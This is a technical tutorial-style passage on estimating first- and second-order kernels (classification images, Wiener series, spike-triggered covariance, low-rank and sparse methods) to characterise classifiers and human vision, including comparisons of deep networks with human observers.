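Vondrick and colleagues note that researchers often treat a classification image as a linear approximation, $f(x) = c \cdot x$. That makes it easy to test. The experimenter estimates $c$ from one set of probes, uses it to predict the classifier's decisions on a second set from the same distribution, and counts how often the two match.

Borji and Lin used their averages to classify real digits, which were very unlike the noise the averages came from, and compared the answers with the true labels. Predicting the network's decisions on fresh noise would instead have shown how well the averages summarised the network's responses to noise.

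Chance error in the estimated template makes its predictions imperfect even for a one-stage classifier. If the angle between the true and estimated templates is θ and the threshold is zero, the two disagree on a fraction θ/π of Gaussian probes. For 784 pixels, the expected agreement is about 89% after 10,000 probes and 99% after a million. Agreement well below these figures is evidence that the classifier isn't using a single template.

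This check can distinguish some of the two-pixel rules whose classification images look alike. With the best threshold, a linear prediction matches every decision of a classifier that adds the pixels. It matches only 87.5% of the decisions of the "either" classifier, which returns A when at least one pixel is positive, and the same percentage for a classifier that needs both pixels to be positive. We can therefore use the score to rule out a sum, but not to tell the other two rules apart.

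The experimenter should compare the score with that of always guessing the most common class. This guess would match 75% of the "either" classifier's decisions, where the most common class is A, and 48% of the clothing network's.

With several classes, the prediction also has to allow for their different frequencies. If $\bar n_k$ is the average noise in class $k$ and $p_k$ is the share of probes in it, a reasonable rule for noise centred on zero is to choose the class with the largest

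$$\bar n_k \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}|\bar n_k|^2 + \sigma^2 \ln p_k$$

This rule is the best possible if the probes in each class form equally wide Gaussian clouds. They generally don't, but the two extra terms still keep the rule from choosing a rare class merely because its average has large values.

### Comparing trials with and without the target

In many experiments, the noise covers a target on some trials and appears alone on others. The experimenter can compute a classification image from each set of trials. For a one-stage classifier with an increasing nonlinearity, the two images have the same shape, apart from chance differences. Listeners in Ahumada's early experiments did not fit this model, because they weighted frequencies differently when the target tone was present than when it was absent.

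The network that outputs the largest of four pixel values has a first-order kernel of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) when the input is unit noise alone. If the target adds 3 to pixel 1, that pixel is nearly always the largest, and the kernel becomes about (0.956, 0.015, 0.015, 0.015). The cosine of the angle between the two kernels is 0.52. A network that averages the pixels would have the same kernel with or without the target, so the cosine would be 1.

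Chance error also makes images differ, so the experimenter needs to know how similar two images would be if only chance separated them. One way is to estimate each image twice from independent sets of probes. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the target-present and target-absent images, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the correlations between repeated estimates of each, then

$$r = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}$$

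estimates the correlation that unlimited trials would give. The correction is unreliable if either image is nearly blank.

When the experimenter presents two signals, such as a 1 and a 7, the same check compares the image from the 1 trials with the image from the 7 trials. The four-class formula adds these two images together, which hides any difference between them. Comparing them before adding them takes no extra probes, but if the classifier rarely makes mistakes, the experimenter will need stronger noise to fill all four groups.

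Matching kernels with and without the target don't prove that there is only one template. If $f = x_1 + x_2 x_3$ and the target changes only pixel 1, the kernel is (1, 0, 0) in both cases. It doesn't show the product of pixels 2 and 3, even though that product accounts for half the variance in $f$ under unit noise.

### How much of the response is linear?

A third check would catch that product. It measures how much of the response's variance the first-order kernel explains. With independent Gaussian noise, the share is

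$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 |k|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

where $k$ is the kernel. For $f = x_1 + x_2 x_3$ it is 50%.

In ordinary use, a trained network gives the same logits whenever it receives the same input, whereas a person's answers can vary. Any variance the linear model leaves unexplained must therefore come from nonlinearity or from error in the estimated kernel.

The logit is a better target than the decision. Suppose a classifier has a perfectly linear logit $u = w \cdot x$ with variance 1, and returns A (coded 1) when $u$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and B (coded 0) otherwise. The kernel explains all the variance in the logit. For the decision, the covariance with $u$ is $\varphi(t)$, the height of the standard bell curve at $t$. If $p$ is the share of A decisions,

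$$R^2 = \frac{\varphi(t)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

With $t = 0$, this is $(1/2\pi)/(1/4) = 2/\pi$, or about 64%. So even a perfect template leaves 36% of the variance in the decisions unexplained, because a straight line can't fit a jump from 0 to 1. Much more is left unexplained when the two decisions are less evenly split.

| Share of probes with decision A | Variance in decisions that a perfect template explains |
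|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 25% | 54% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

These figures are the highest scores that any classifier could reach with that share of A decisions, so an experimenter who has only decisions can still use them. The score depends on how far the average A probe lies from the centre. The average lies furthest out in a given direction when the classifier picks exactly the probes furthest in that direction, which amounts to putting a threshold on one template. The "either" classifier scores 42%, clearly below the 54% possible when the classes split 75 to 25.

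How well a kernel explains a network can also depend on whether it is tested against the logit or the decision. In the gain-control example with a threshold of zero, the kernel predicts every decision but explains only 86% of the variance in the logit. It could therefore satisfy someone who wants to know how the network decides, but not someone who wants to know how confident the network is.

Chance error in the kernel inflates $|k|^2$, because squaring makes negative errors positive too. With $d$ pixels and $N$ probes, this adds about $d/N$ to the measured share, or 8 percentage points for 784 pixels and 10,000 probes. The experimenter can remove the bias by splitting the probes in half, estimating a kernel from each half, and replacing $|k|^2$ with the dot product $k_1 \cdot k_2$. The errors in the two kernels are independent, so they cancel on average.

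Estimating the linear share of the logit's variance takes far fewer probes than producing a clear picture. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, the chance error at each pixel after 100,000 probes is still larger than the value being measured, even for an evenly spread linear template. The same probes measure the linear share to within about one percentage point, because the pixel errors largely cancel when summed. An experimenter can therefore find out early whether a linear picture would describe the network well enough to justify the remaining trials.

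## How are pairwise interactions estimated from the same trials?

When a linear summary explains little of a classifier's response, the experimenter can learn more from the same trials by multiplying each pair of pixel values and averaging the products. These averages can reveal effects that single-pixel averages miss. In the four-pixel example with values of +1 and −1, a classifier that returned A when pixels 1 and 2 had the same sign produced a blank classification image. But the product of those two pixels is +1 on every A trial and −1 on every B trial, so its average separates the decisions completely. This is a pairwise interaction, an effect of two pixels together that isn't the sum of their separate effects.

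### The Volterra and Wiener series

A Volterra series writes the response as a polynomial in the input values:

$$f(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \sum_{i,j,k} h_{ijk}\,x_i x_j x_k + \dots$$

The order of a term is the number of input values multiplied together in it, so pairwise interactions belong to order two.

The formula looks like a Taylor series, whose coefficients come from the derivatives of $f$ at one point. Volterra coefficients can instead be fitted over a range of inputs, so $f$ doesn't need derivatives. xcorr points out that a Volterra series can therefore approximate a response that jumps or varies at random. For example, $|x|$ has no slope at zero and so no Taylor series there. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 1, its best-fitting quadratic is $0.40 + 0.40x^2$, which accounts for 88% of its variance.

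Wiener rearranged the polynomial so that terms of different orders are uncorrelated under Gaussian noise. In Volterra's form, $x$ and $x^3$ rise and fall together, so the best coefficient for one depends on whether the fit includes the other. Wiener's series replaces $x^3$ with $x^3 - 3\sigma^2 x$, which is uncorrelated with $x$. For the cubic response in the section on noise levels, this gives

$$x - \tfrac{1}{3}x^3 = (1 - \sigma^2)\,x - \tfrac{1}{3}\,(x^3 - 3\sigma^2 x)$$

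The left side is the Volterra form, and its coefficients are the same at every noise level. On the right, the coefficient of $x$ is $1 - \sigma^2$, the first-order kernel that changed sign as the noise got stronger. Over the range of the noise, a straight line fits part of the cubic term, and Wiener's series includes that part in its linear term.

With uncorrelated terms, the experimenter can estimate one order at a time. xcorr's procedure is to average the responses, subtract that average, fit the linear term, subtract that too, and then average what remains against the products of pixel values. Up to order two, the result is

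$$f(x) \approx k_0 + k \cdot x + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^T K x - \sigma^2 \sum_i K_{ii}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the first-order kernel and the matrix $K$ is the second-order kernel. For two different pixels, $K_{ij}$ is the coefficient of the product $x_i x_j$. The last sum makes the quadratic term average zero, since each $x_i^2$ averages σ². xcorr includes the factor of ½ in the kernel, so its entries are half those of $K$.

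### The average curvature

The second-order kernel comes from an identity like the one for the average gradient:

$$E[(x x^T - \sigma^2 I)\,f(x)] = \sigma^4\,E[\nabla^2 f(x)]$$

The matrix $x x^T$ holds all the products $x_i x_j$, and $I$ has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The matrix $\nabla^2 f$ holds the second derivatives, or curvature, of $f$. Its entry for pixels $i$ and $j$ is the rate at which the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. The second-order kernel $K$ is the average curvature, $E[\nabla^2 f]$, so the experimenter can find it by dividing the left side by σ⁴.

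The proof uses the Gaussian identity twice. Treating $x_j f$ as the response and applying the identity to pixel $i$ gives

$$E[x_i x_j f] = \sigma^2\,E\!\left[\frac{\partial (x_j f)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

If $i$ and $j$ are different pixels, the right side is $\sigma^2 E[x_j\,\partial f/\partial x_i]$, and a second application turns it into $\sigma^4 E[\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j]$. If they are the same pixel, the product rule adds $\sigma^2 E[f]$, which the term $-\sigma^2 I$ removes. For correlated Gaussian noise with covariance $C$, the same steps give $C\,E[\nabla^2 f]\,C$, and the experimenter must multiply by $C^{-1}$ on the left and right to recover $E[\nabla^2 f]$.

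A positive entry $K_{ij}$ means that, on average, brightening pixel $j$ increases the effect of pixel $i$ on the output, and a negative entry means that it decreases that effect. Therefore, if the starting image changes by a small amount $b$, the first-order kernel changes by $K b$. For $f = x_1 x_2$, $K$ has 0s on its diagonal and 1s off it, so $K b$ is $(b_2, b_1)$, which is the kernel that the starting image $(b_1, b_2)$ produced.

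A ReLU network's response has no curvature within a region where the same units stay on. All of its curvature lies at the borders where units switch, so second derivatives computed at a million random probes would almost certainly all be zero. Averaging products avoids this problem because the noise falls on both sides of each border.

### Covariance within a decision

Physiologists usually estimate second-order effects through the spike-triggered covariance, which describes how stimuli that preceded a spike varied around their average. They have applied it to motion-sensitive neurons in insects, the songbird forebrain, the retina and the mammalian cortex. With a classifier, one of the decisions takes the place of the spike:

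1. Collect the $N_A$ probes that led to decision A and subtract their average, $\bar x_A$.
2. Compute their covariance matrix, $C_A = \frac{1}{N_A - 1}\sum (x - \bar x_A)(x - \bar x_A)^T$.
3. Compare it with $\sigma^2 I$, the covariance of all the probes. Along any direction $u$ of length 1, the A probes have variance $u^T C_A u$.
4. Find the eigenvectors of $C_A$. These are directions at right angles to each other that include the ones with the largest and smallest variance. The eigenvalue that goes with each eigenvector is the variance along it.

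For the classifier that returns A when pixels 1 and 2 have the same sign, probed with unit Gaussian noise, each pixel still has mean zero and variance 1 on A trials, but the two pixels now have a covariance of 0.64. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix are (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.64, and (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.36. In a scatter plot, the A probes form a cloud stretched along the diagonal where the pixels are equal, and the B probes form the same cloud rotated by 90 degrees.

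According to Schwartz and colleagues, this method needs Gaussian noise, whereas the average needs only spherical symmetry. Gaussian values along perpendicular directions are independent, so a classifier that selects probes by their value along one direction doesn't change the variance along the others. If all the probes instead lie on the surface of a sphere, a probe with a large value in one direction must have smaller values overall in the others, so the selection changes the variance even in directions that the classifier ignores.

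Many research groups subtract the average, as in step 1. In their examples, Schwartz and colleagues go further and remove each probe's component along the average, so the covariance can reveal only directions at right angles to it. They report that the variants of the method converge on the same set of directions when combined with the average.

### Covariance differences between decisions

Psychologists usually have two decisions to compare. Neri (2004), in *Estimation of nonlinear psychophysical kernels*, extended classification images to second-order effects by using the covariance of the noise as well as its average. In the two-class form, the estimate is $C_A - C_B$. With two signals, the four covariances combine with the same signs as the four averages in an ordinary classification image:

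$$(C_{AA} + C_{BA}) - (C_{AB} + C_{BB})$$

Neri also considered a different approach, which searches for the kernels that best reproduce the observer's responses when used in a simulation.

In the two-class form with noise alone, the covariance difference is related to the second-order kernel of the decision by

$$C_A - C_B = \frac{\sigma^4 K}{p_A(1 - p_A)} - (1 - 2p_A)\,c\,c^T$$

where $p_A$ is the share of A decisions and $c$ is the classification image. If the decisions are equally common, the last term vanishes and the difference is $4\sigma^4 K$. Otherwise, the difference contains a matrix made from the classification image, because subtracting each group's average removes more from the rarer group. An experimenter can avoid this term by averaging the raw products in each group and leaving the group averages in.

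For two different pixels, the chance error in the difference between the average products is about $2\sigma^2/\sqrt{N}$. With σ = 1 and 10,000 trials, this is 0.02, the same as for a single pixel in a classification image. Any one pair can therefore be measured as precisely as any one pixel, although an image has far more pairs than pixels.

### Rules that the first order could not separate

Averaging the product of two pixel values and the classifier's output over trials distinguishes two-pixel rules whose classification images look alike. If $f$ is the sign of $x_1 x_2$, then $x_1 x_2 f$ equals $|x_1||x_2|$, which averages $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, for noise with σ = 1. The table codes A as 1 and B as 0, which halves the average.

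| Decision A when | Share of A decisions | $E[x_1 x_2 f]$ | $E[(x_1^2 - 1) f]$ | Variance of $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ on A trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the pixels have the same sign | 50% | +0.318 | 0 | 0.36 |
| both pixels are positive | 25% | +0.159 | 0 | 0.36 |
| either pixel is positive | 75% | −0.159 | 0 | 1.21 |
| their sum is above 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| their sum is above 0.954 | 25% | +0.107 | +0.107 | 1 |

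When both pixels must be positive, the average product is $0.399^2$, or 0.159, because the positive half of each pixel's bell curve contributes 0.399. The "either" rule is the same rule with both pixels' signs reversed and the decisions swapped. Reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged, but swapping the decisions changes the sign of the result, giving −0.159. For the sum with a threshold at zero, the average is zero because every probe and its negative have the same product and opposite decisions.

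The interaction is positive if the classifier needs both pixels to be bright, because brightening one then has more effect when the other is bright. It is negative if either pixel is enough, because a second bright pixel adds little. The same pattern appears with logits, where the entry for the pair is +0.28 for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, −0.28 for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and 0 for the mean, although all three have the same first-order kernel.

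The second-order kernel also adds to the share of the logit's variance that the summary explains. The addition is

$$\frac{\sigma^4 \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

| Decision variable | Linear terms only | Linear and pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 x_3$ | 50% | 100% |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 73% | 97% |
| $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ | 51% | 87% |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | 3% | 88% |
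| $\lvert x_1 + x_2\rvert - \lvert x_1 - x_2\rvert$ | 0% | 88% |
| $x_1/(1 + x_2^2)$ | 86% | 86% |

The edge detector with two slightly unequal polarities had a first-order kernel of only (0.1, −0.1). Its second-order kernel has entries of about 0.51 on the diagonal and −0.51 off it, which show the detector's large response to both kinds of edge.

The second-order kernel adds nothing for the gain-control network in the last row, because every entry of the kernel is zero. Pixel 2 changes how much pixel 1 affects the output, but by the same amount whether pixel 2 is bright or dark. The interaction is therefore between $x_1$ and $x_2^2$, which makes it a third-order term.

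Recording the network's decisions can still reveal pixel 2's influence. If the network returns A when the logit exceeds 0.5, pixel 2 is usually close to zero on A trials, and its variance on those trials is about 0.39 instead of 1.

### One template can also produce a second-order kernel

A second-order effect isn't proof that a classifier has several stages. If the response is $g(w \cdot x)$, with one template $w$ and one nonlinearity $g$, then applying the chain rule twice gives

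$$K = E[g''(w \cdot x)]\;w\,w^T$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the template, so the matrix has rank one. For a template of length 1, unit noise and a threshold at $t$, the factor in front is $t\,\varphi(t)$, where $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$. This factor is zero when the threshold is zero. At any other threshold, the classifier has a second-order kernel even though its logit is linear. Neri reached the same conclusion about observers in 2004. The estimate for a single filter is correctly blank if the observer has no bias towards one answer, but can contain traces of the filter if the observer is biased.

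The classifier in the last row of the table of rules, which compares the sum of the pixels with 0.954, is an example. Its kernel has a positive entry for the pair, so an experimenter who looked only at that entry might conclude that the classifier needs both pixels. The diagonal entries distinguish it from the classifier that does need both, which has zeros there. All four entries of the sum classifier's kernel are 0.107, because the kernel is a rank-one matrix along (1, 1). This comparison is impossible with binary noise, because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1, so the diagonal contains no information.

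The sum and the "both" rule also differ in their variance at right angles to the classification image, which here is the variance of the difference between the two pixels. For either version of the sum, this variance is the same on A trials as in all the probes, because a one-stage classifier's response doesn't depend on the difference. For the "both" rule it falls to 0.36, because two positive values tend to be closer together than a positive and a negative one. Schwartz and colleagues isolate this evidence by removing the component along the average.

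If the experimenter recorded decisions among more than two classes, even a change of variance at right angles to the classification image doesn't prove that a network has hidden layers. Suppose a linear classifier computes the logits 0, $-x_1$ and $-x_2$ for classes A, B and C. It chooses A exactly when both pixels are positive, so its decisions for A have the same second-order kernel as the "both" rule. Each logit has a second-order kernel of zero, which is another reason to record logits.

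### Eigenvectors as candidate filters

A second-order kernel for 13 pixels has 91 distinct entries, and a list of them is hard to interpret. Eigenvectors make it simpler. If $K$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ of length 1 and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, then

$$x^T K x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(u_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector acts as a template. The system squares the template's output, then adds the result if the eigenvalue is positive or subtracts it if the eigenvalue is negative. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (Neri, 2018) uses eigenvectors as possible filters in a model that adds the output of one linear template to the squared outputs of several others.

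The eigenvectors sometimes match the network's actual parts. For $|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|$, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues of about +1.13 and −1.13. Apart from length and sign, these are the templates of the network's four ReLU units. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, which suits this network because it responds equally to each pattern and its negative.

The eigenvectors don't always match the network's templates. The network that outputs the largest of four pixels uses the templates (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Its second-order kernel has 0.26 on the diagonal and −0.09 everywhere else. One eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, with an eigenvalue of zero. The other three all have the eigenvalue 0.34, so any three directions at right angles to the first and to each other are equally valid. None of them can be a single-pixel template. Although the kernel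 doesn't reveal the four templates, it does distinguish this network from one that outputs the mean, which has no curvature.

Eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other, but the filters in a real system need not be, so it is safer to read the eigenvectors with clearly nonzero eigenvalues, together with the classification image, as spanning the directions the system uses. Schwartz and colleagues treat the covariance this way. They then estimate how the response depends on the stimulus's components along those directions, without assuming that the system squares anything.

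This makes the method more flexible than stopping a Wiener series at order two, which commits the experimenter to a quadratic response. Schwartz and colleagues note that a quadratic can't describe divisive gain control, and that the sharp thresholds and saturation common in neurons need many polynomial terms. Chichilnisky notes that the Wiener approach can in principle describe a neuron of any complexity, but that it needs large amounts of data and its high-order kernels are hard to interpret. The more flexible method is also limited by data, since physiological recordings usually contain only enough to map the response freely along one or two directions. With more directions, the experimenter has to assume something about the form of the response.

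### Which eigenvalues are real?

Even if the noise is unrelated to the decisions, it will vary more in some directions than others by chance, and the eigenvectors pick out the most extreme directions. With 5,000 A trials, the eigenvalues of $C_A$ would then range from about 0.90 to 1.10 times σ² for 13 pixels, and from about 0.36 to 1.95 times σ² for the 784 pixels of a digit image. With 13 pixels, a measured variance of 1.6 times σ² would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the noise and the decisions are related, but with 784 it would be within the range expected by chance.

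Neri's 2018 study sets the limits by shuffling. It pairs the noise from each trial with the response from another trial, which breaks any link between the noise and the responses without changing either. The eigenvalues computed from many shuffled data sets show the range that chance can produce, and the study keeps only eigenvalues from the real data that fall outside this range.

An eigenvalue that passes this test shows that the decision is related to the noise along that direction, but not why. A single template with an off-centre threshold can also produce such an eigenvalue, so the experimenter still has to check whether the eigenvector is just the classification image again.

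### Describing a system and identifying its parts

In the 2018 study, Neri prefers the word "descriptor" to "kernel" to distinguish describing data from identifying parts of the system that produced them. Anyone can compute averages, covariances and eigenvectors from the recorded trials of any system. But calling an eigenvector a filter inside the system requires assuming, here, that the system adds the response of a linear template to the squared responses of other templates. It also requires assuming that the measured covariances approximate the quadratic part of the system's decision variable, despite the added target and the final yes-or-no choice.

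A description can still rule out a proposed mechanism. *Visual detection under uncertainty operates via an early static, not late dynamic* argues against the MAX model using the diagonal of the second-order kernel, which pairs each bar in the display with itself. The largest of several straight lines never curves downwards, so the diagonal for a maximum can't be negative. The paper derives the same prediction for people's choices between two displays.

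In the paper's alternative model, the decision variable is $\sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i)$, where $\phi$ distorts the brightness of each bar before the template $w$ weights it. The diagonal entries of the model's kernel are $w_i\,E[\phi''(x_i)]$, so the diagonal has the same shape as the template, including any negative parts. When the target was confined to one or three positions, the observers' diagonals were significantly negative on either side of the centre. The diagonal also resembled the first-order kernel in all but the most uncertain condition.

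A badly calibrated monitor could have distorted the brightness of the display. As a check, six observers also looked for a dark bar. The first-order kernel changed sign, but the second-order kernel did not. Such a monitor would have distorted the display in the same way for both tasks, and both kernels would have changed sign.

These results don't identify a mechanism in the brain. The paper recommends treating the alternative as an abstract description, partly because the distortion seemed to depend on the task, which would be odd for an early stage of vision.

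### Human vision at different contrasts

Neri's 2018 study applied both orders of analysis to 614,050 trials. On each trial, observers saw two patterns of 13 vertical bars with random brightness, each for 50 milliseconds. In the main task, they said which pattern had an extra-bright bar in the middle. Other versions used a dark bar, a bar that could be bright or dark, a choice between bright and dark, or patterns shown at the centre of gaze. The target bar's brightness was one to four times the standard deviation of the noise. The contrast of the whole pattern, target and noise together, also took four values, from about 1% to 8%.

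Neri measured departures from a single linear template by combining two signs: a stronger first-order kernel from noise shown with the target than from noise shown without it, and structure in the second-order kernel relative to the first. By this measure, observers were close to linear at high contrast and markedly nonlinear at low contrast. The strength of the target relative to the noise made no clear difference.

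The trend is statistically reliable but modest, with a correlation between contrast and linearity that averaged 0.2 over 148 estimates. Neri warns that a single index can mislead because there is no unique way to rank systems by nonlinearity. Individual estimates were noisy because each observer provided only about 1,000 trials for each combination of task, contrast and target strength.

The first-order kernel also changed shape, becoming more sharply tuned as contrast fell (an average correlation of −0.6), but the eigenvectors of the second-order kernel did not. Neri takes this as evidence that the sharper tuning isn't an artefact of noisier measurement, which would have affected both kernels.

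Observers don't have to switch strategies for this to happen, since Neri reproduced the main trends with a fixed circuit. The circuit has two branches that start with the same filters. One branch stays linear, while the other squares the filters' outputs and divides them by their total activity. The division limits the squared branch as contrast rises, so the linear branch gains influence.

### Deep networks on the same task

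Neri (2022), in *Deep networks may capture biological behavior for shallow, but not deep*, gave deep convolutional networks the same stimuli and tasks as the human observers and analysed their decisions in the same way. Some networks matched people on simple measures, such as the percentage of targets detected, but more detailed measures showed large differences.

Neri's laboratory describes results for LeNet-5, a small, classic convolutional network, on a web page titled *machine learning*. The network easily learned to detect the bar, and its sensitivity closely matched that of people across all combinations of contrast and target strength. Its first-order kernels differed substantially from people's, especially in how they changed with those two variables, and its second-order kernels differed even more. Other popular networks and detection tasks gave similar results. Starting from a network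 already trained on something else didn't remove the discrepancies.

The networks could produce human-like kernels. When Neri trained them on unstructured random input to imitate a circuit designed to stand in for a human observer, they also learned the detailed behaviour. They had evidently not needed that behaviour to learn to detect the bar, since a network can reach the same accuracy in other ways.

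This comparison doesn't depend on reading the kernels as mechanisms. Two systems that respond identically to the same noise must have the same kernels, apart from chance error, so a reliable difference in shape means they respond differently. Systems that respond differently can still share a kernel, as $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and the mean do at first order. A first-order match would therefore have been weak evidence that a network processes images as people do, and a second-order match would have been stronger but still incomplete evidence.

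The laboratory page also describes unpublished work in which nine people looked for a bar in photographs of natural scenes over about 130,000 trials. The researchers computed separate filters for bars that followed the lines of the scene and bars that cut across them. Filters from the image classifier AlexNet looked entirely different from the human ones, while those from SqueezeNet appeared similar. VGG had nearly the same filter in every condition, as a system with a single fixed template would. People's filters may depend on the structure of the scene, but the similarity to SqueezeNet has so far been judged only by eye.

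## How can interactions be estimated when there are too many pairs to measure?

A 28 by 28 image of a digit has 784 pixels, so its second-order kernel has 784 × 785 ÷ 2 = 307,720 distinct entries, including one for each pixel paired with itself. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its kernel has about 11.3 billion distinct entries, which would take 45 gigabytes to store at four bytes each.

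An experimenter can still find a strong interaction between two particular pixels, but testing so many pairs requires a stricter threshold. At three standard errors, chance alone produces about 830 false interactions in the digit image and 31 million in the photograph. A threshold of 4.7 standard errors for the digit image and 6.5 for the photograph brings the expected number below one in each.

Interactions spread thinly over many pairs are much harder to measure. Suppose a network squares the output of one template of length 1, spread evenly over $d$ pixels. With unit noise, every entry of the kernel has size $2/d$, and a typical entry is as large as its chance error only after about $d^2/2$ trials, which is about 307,000 for the digit and 11.3 billion for the photograph. The trials for the photograph would take nearly 18 days at the speed Borji and Lin reached with ResNet152 on much smaller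 images.

### Keeping a few filters

If the interactions come from $r$ templates whose outputs the network squares and then adds or subtracts, the kernel has rank $r$:

$$K = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \lambda_k\, w_k w_k^T$$

Such a matrix contains only $rd - r(r-1)/2$ independent numbers. With four templates, this is 3,130 for the digit and about 602,000 for the photograph. Estimating an eigenvector also takes far fewer trials than estimating any single entry reliably, because an eigenvector pools the evidence from all the entries. The number of trials needed is roughly proportional to the number of pixels.

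Lazar, Ukani and Zhou (2018), in *Sparse Functional Identification of Complex Cells from Spike Times*, used this idea on simulated complex cells, each of which squares and adds the outputs of two filters. The sum drives a spike generator, so the time between two spikes gives one linear equation about the kernel $H$. Finding the matrix of lowest rank that satisfies all the equations is computationally intractable. They therefore solve an easier problem:

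$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{Tr}(H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Tr}(\Psi_k H) = q_k \text{ for every } k, \quad H \succeq 0$$

The matrix $\Psi_k$ comes from the stimulus and $q_k$ from the spike times. For a network with a purely quadratic logit, $\Psi_k$ would be $x_k x_k^T$ and $q_k$ would be the logit for probe $x_k$. The condition $H \succeq 0$ rules out negative eigenvalues, and the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so minimising the trace tends to push most of them to zero.

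For larger inputs, they write $H$ as the product of two narrow matrices with $r$ columns each. The algorithm starts close to the spike-triggered covariance, then repeatedly holds one matrix fixed and solves for the other by least squares.

Lazar and colleagues used stimuli with 41 dimensions, so solving for every entry of the kernel would have taken at least 861 measurements per cell. To test the low-rank method, they estimated the kernels of 19 cells and used them to reconstruct 100 new stimuli from the cells' spikes. The reconstructions were perfect once the kernel estimates used more than 19 trials, or roughly 140 spikes per cell. They also report that their method substantially outperformed the spike-triggered covariance and two other fitted models.

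These cells had exactly the form the method requires, and no noise. A network's logit has no noise either, but any part of it that isn't quadratic acts like noise in the fit. Some networks also subtract squares. For the network that computes $|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|$, $H$ has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so the experimenter would have to drop the condition $H \succeq 0$ and minimise the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values.

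The method fails when many templates matter equally. A network that outputs the value of the brightest pixel in a digit image has 783 equal eigenvalues, and keeping only a few would discard nearly all of its interactions. Image classifiers commonly pool over position, so this example is realistic.

### Selecting a few products

If only a few pairs of pixels interact, the experimenter can treat the problem as a regression in which most weights are zero. For decisions between A and B, the model is

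$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}, \qquad u = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i \le j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

The fit maximises the log probability of the recorded decisions minus a penalty $\lambda\left(\sum|w_i| + \sum|w_{ij}|\right)$. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets a weight to exactly zero unless a nonzero value would raise the log probability by more than it raises the penalty.

When $s$ out of $p$ possible terms matter, the number of trials needed grows roughly as $s \ln p$. Going from the digit to the photograph less than doubles $\ln p$, from 12.6 to 23.1, but it multiplies the number of products the computer has to consider by 37,000. Even for the digit, 10,000 trials produce a table of 3.1 billion products.

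*Information theoretic and machine learning approaches to quantify non-linear visual feature interaction* (Alemi-Neissi, Baldassi and colleagues, 2012) tested regression on simulated observers that had to distinguish two objects seen through bubbles masks. One object's template had two features. Different observers combined the evidence for these features by multiplying, taking the larger value or adding. The researchers fitted a regularised logistic regression on pixels and their products to the multiplying observer's responses. The regression matched 100% of the responses used for fitting and 87% of new ones, and its largest weights were on products.

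The gap between 100% and 87% shows overfitting, and the test was favourable because the observer did multiply. Alemi-Neissi and colleagues had only begun to try classifiers that force most weights to zero. In a separate analysis, they measured how much information the product, maximum and sum of each pair of pixels carried about the responses. The combination the observer used carried significantly more information than the other two.

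Including products only for pixels that have a clear first-order effect can miss important interactions. For example, if a classifier returns A when two pixels have the same sign, neither pixel has a first-order effect, so their product would be left out. Sparsity also depends on how the experimenter describes the input. Squaring a single template that covers 50 pixels produces 1,275 nonzero entries, so a system with few filters may not be sparse in pixels.

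### Fitting all the products without listing them

Polynomial kernel regression fits every product without writing any of them down. Matthias Franz and Bernhard Schölkopf connected this technique with the Volterra and Wiener series in 2006, in work that xcorr recommends as an exposition of the theory. Here a "kernel" is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, which is different from a first-order or second-order kernel. For terms up to order two, it is

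$$(1 + x \cdot x')^2 = 1 + 2\sum_i x_i x'_i + \sum_{i,j} (x_i x_j)(x'_i x'_j)$$

The right side compares two inputs on a constant, all their pixels and all their pixel products. The left side gives the same number from a single dot product.

The experimenter computes this similarity for every pair of probes and stores it in an $N$ by $N$ matrix $G$. With the responses in a vector $y$, the regression weights are $\alpha = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} y$, where $\lambda$ again penalises large coefficients. The fitted function is $\sum_n \alpha_n (1 + x_n \cdot x)^2$, and expanding it gives the terms of the series:

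$$h_0 = \sum_n \alpha_n, \qquad h_1 = 2\sum_n \alpha_n x_n, \qquad h_2 = \sum_n \alpha_n\, x_n x_n^T$$

The method can be checked by hand on two pixels. Suppose the four probes are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the response is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ. Each probe has a similarity of 9 to itself and 1 to each of the others. With $\lambda = 0$, the weights are ⅛, −⅛, −⅛ and ⅛. The constant and linear terms are then zero, and $h_2$ has ½ in both off-diagonal positions and zeros on the diagonal. The fitted function is therefore $x_1 x_2$, which is correct.

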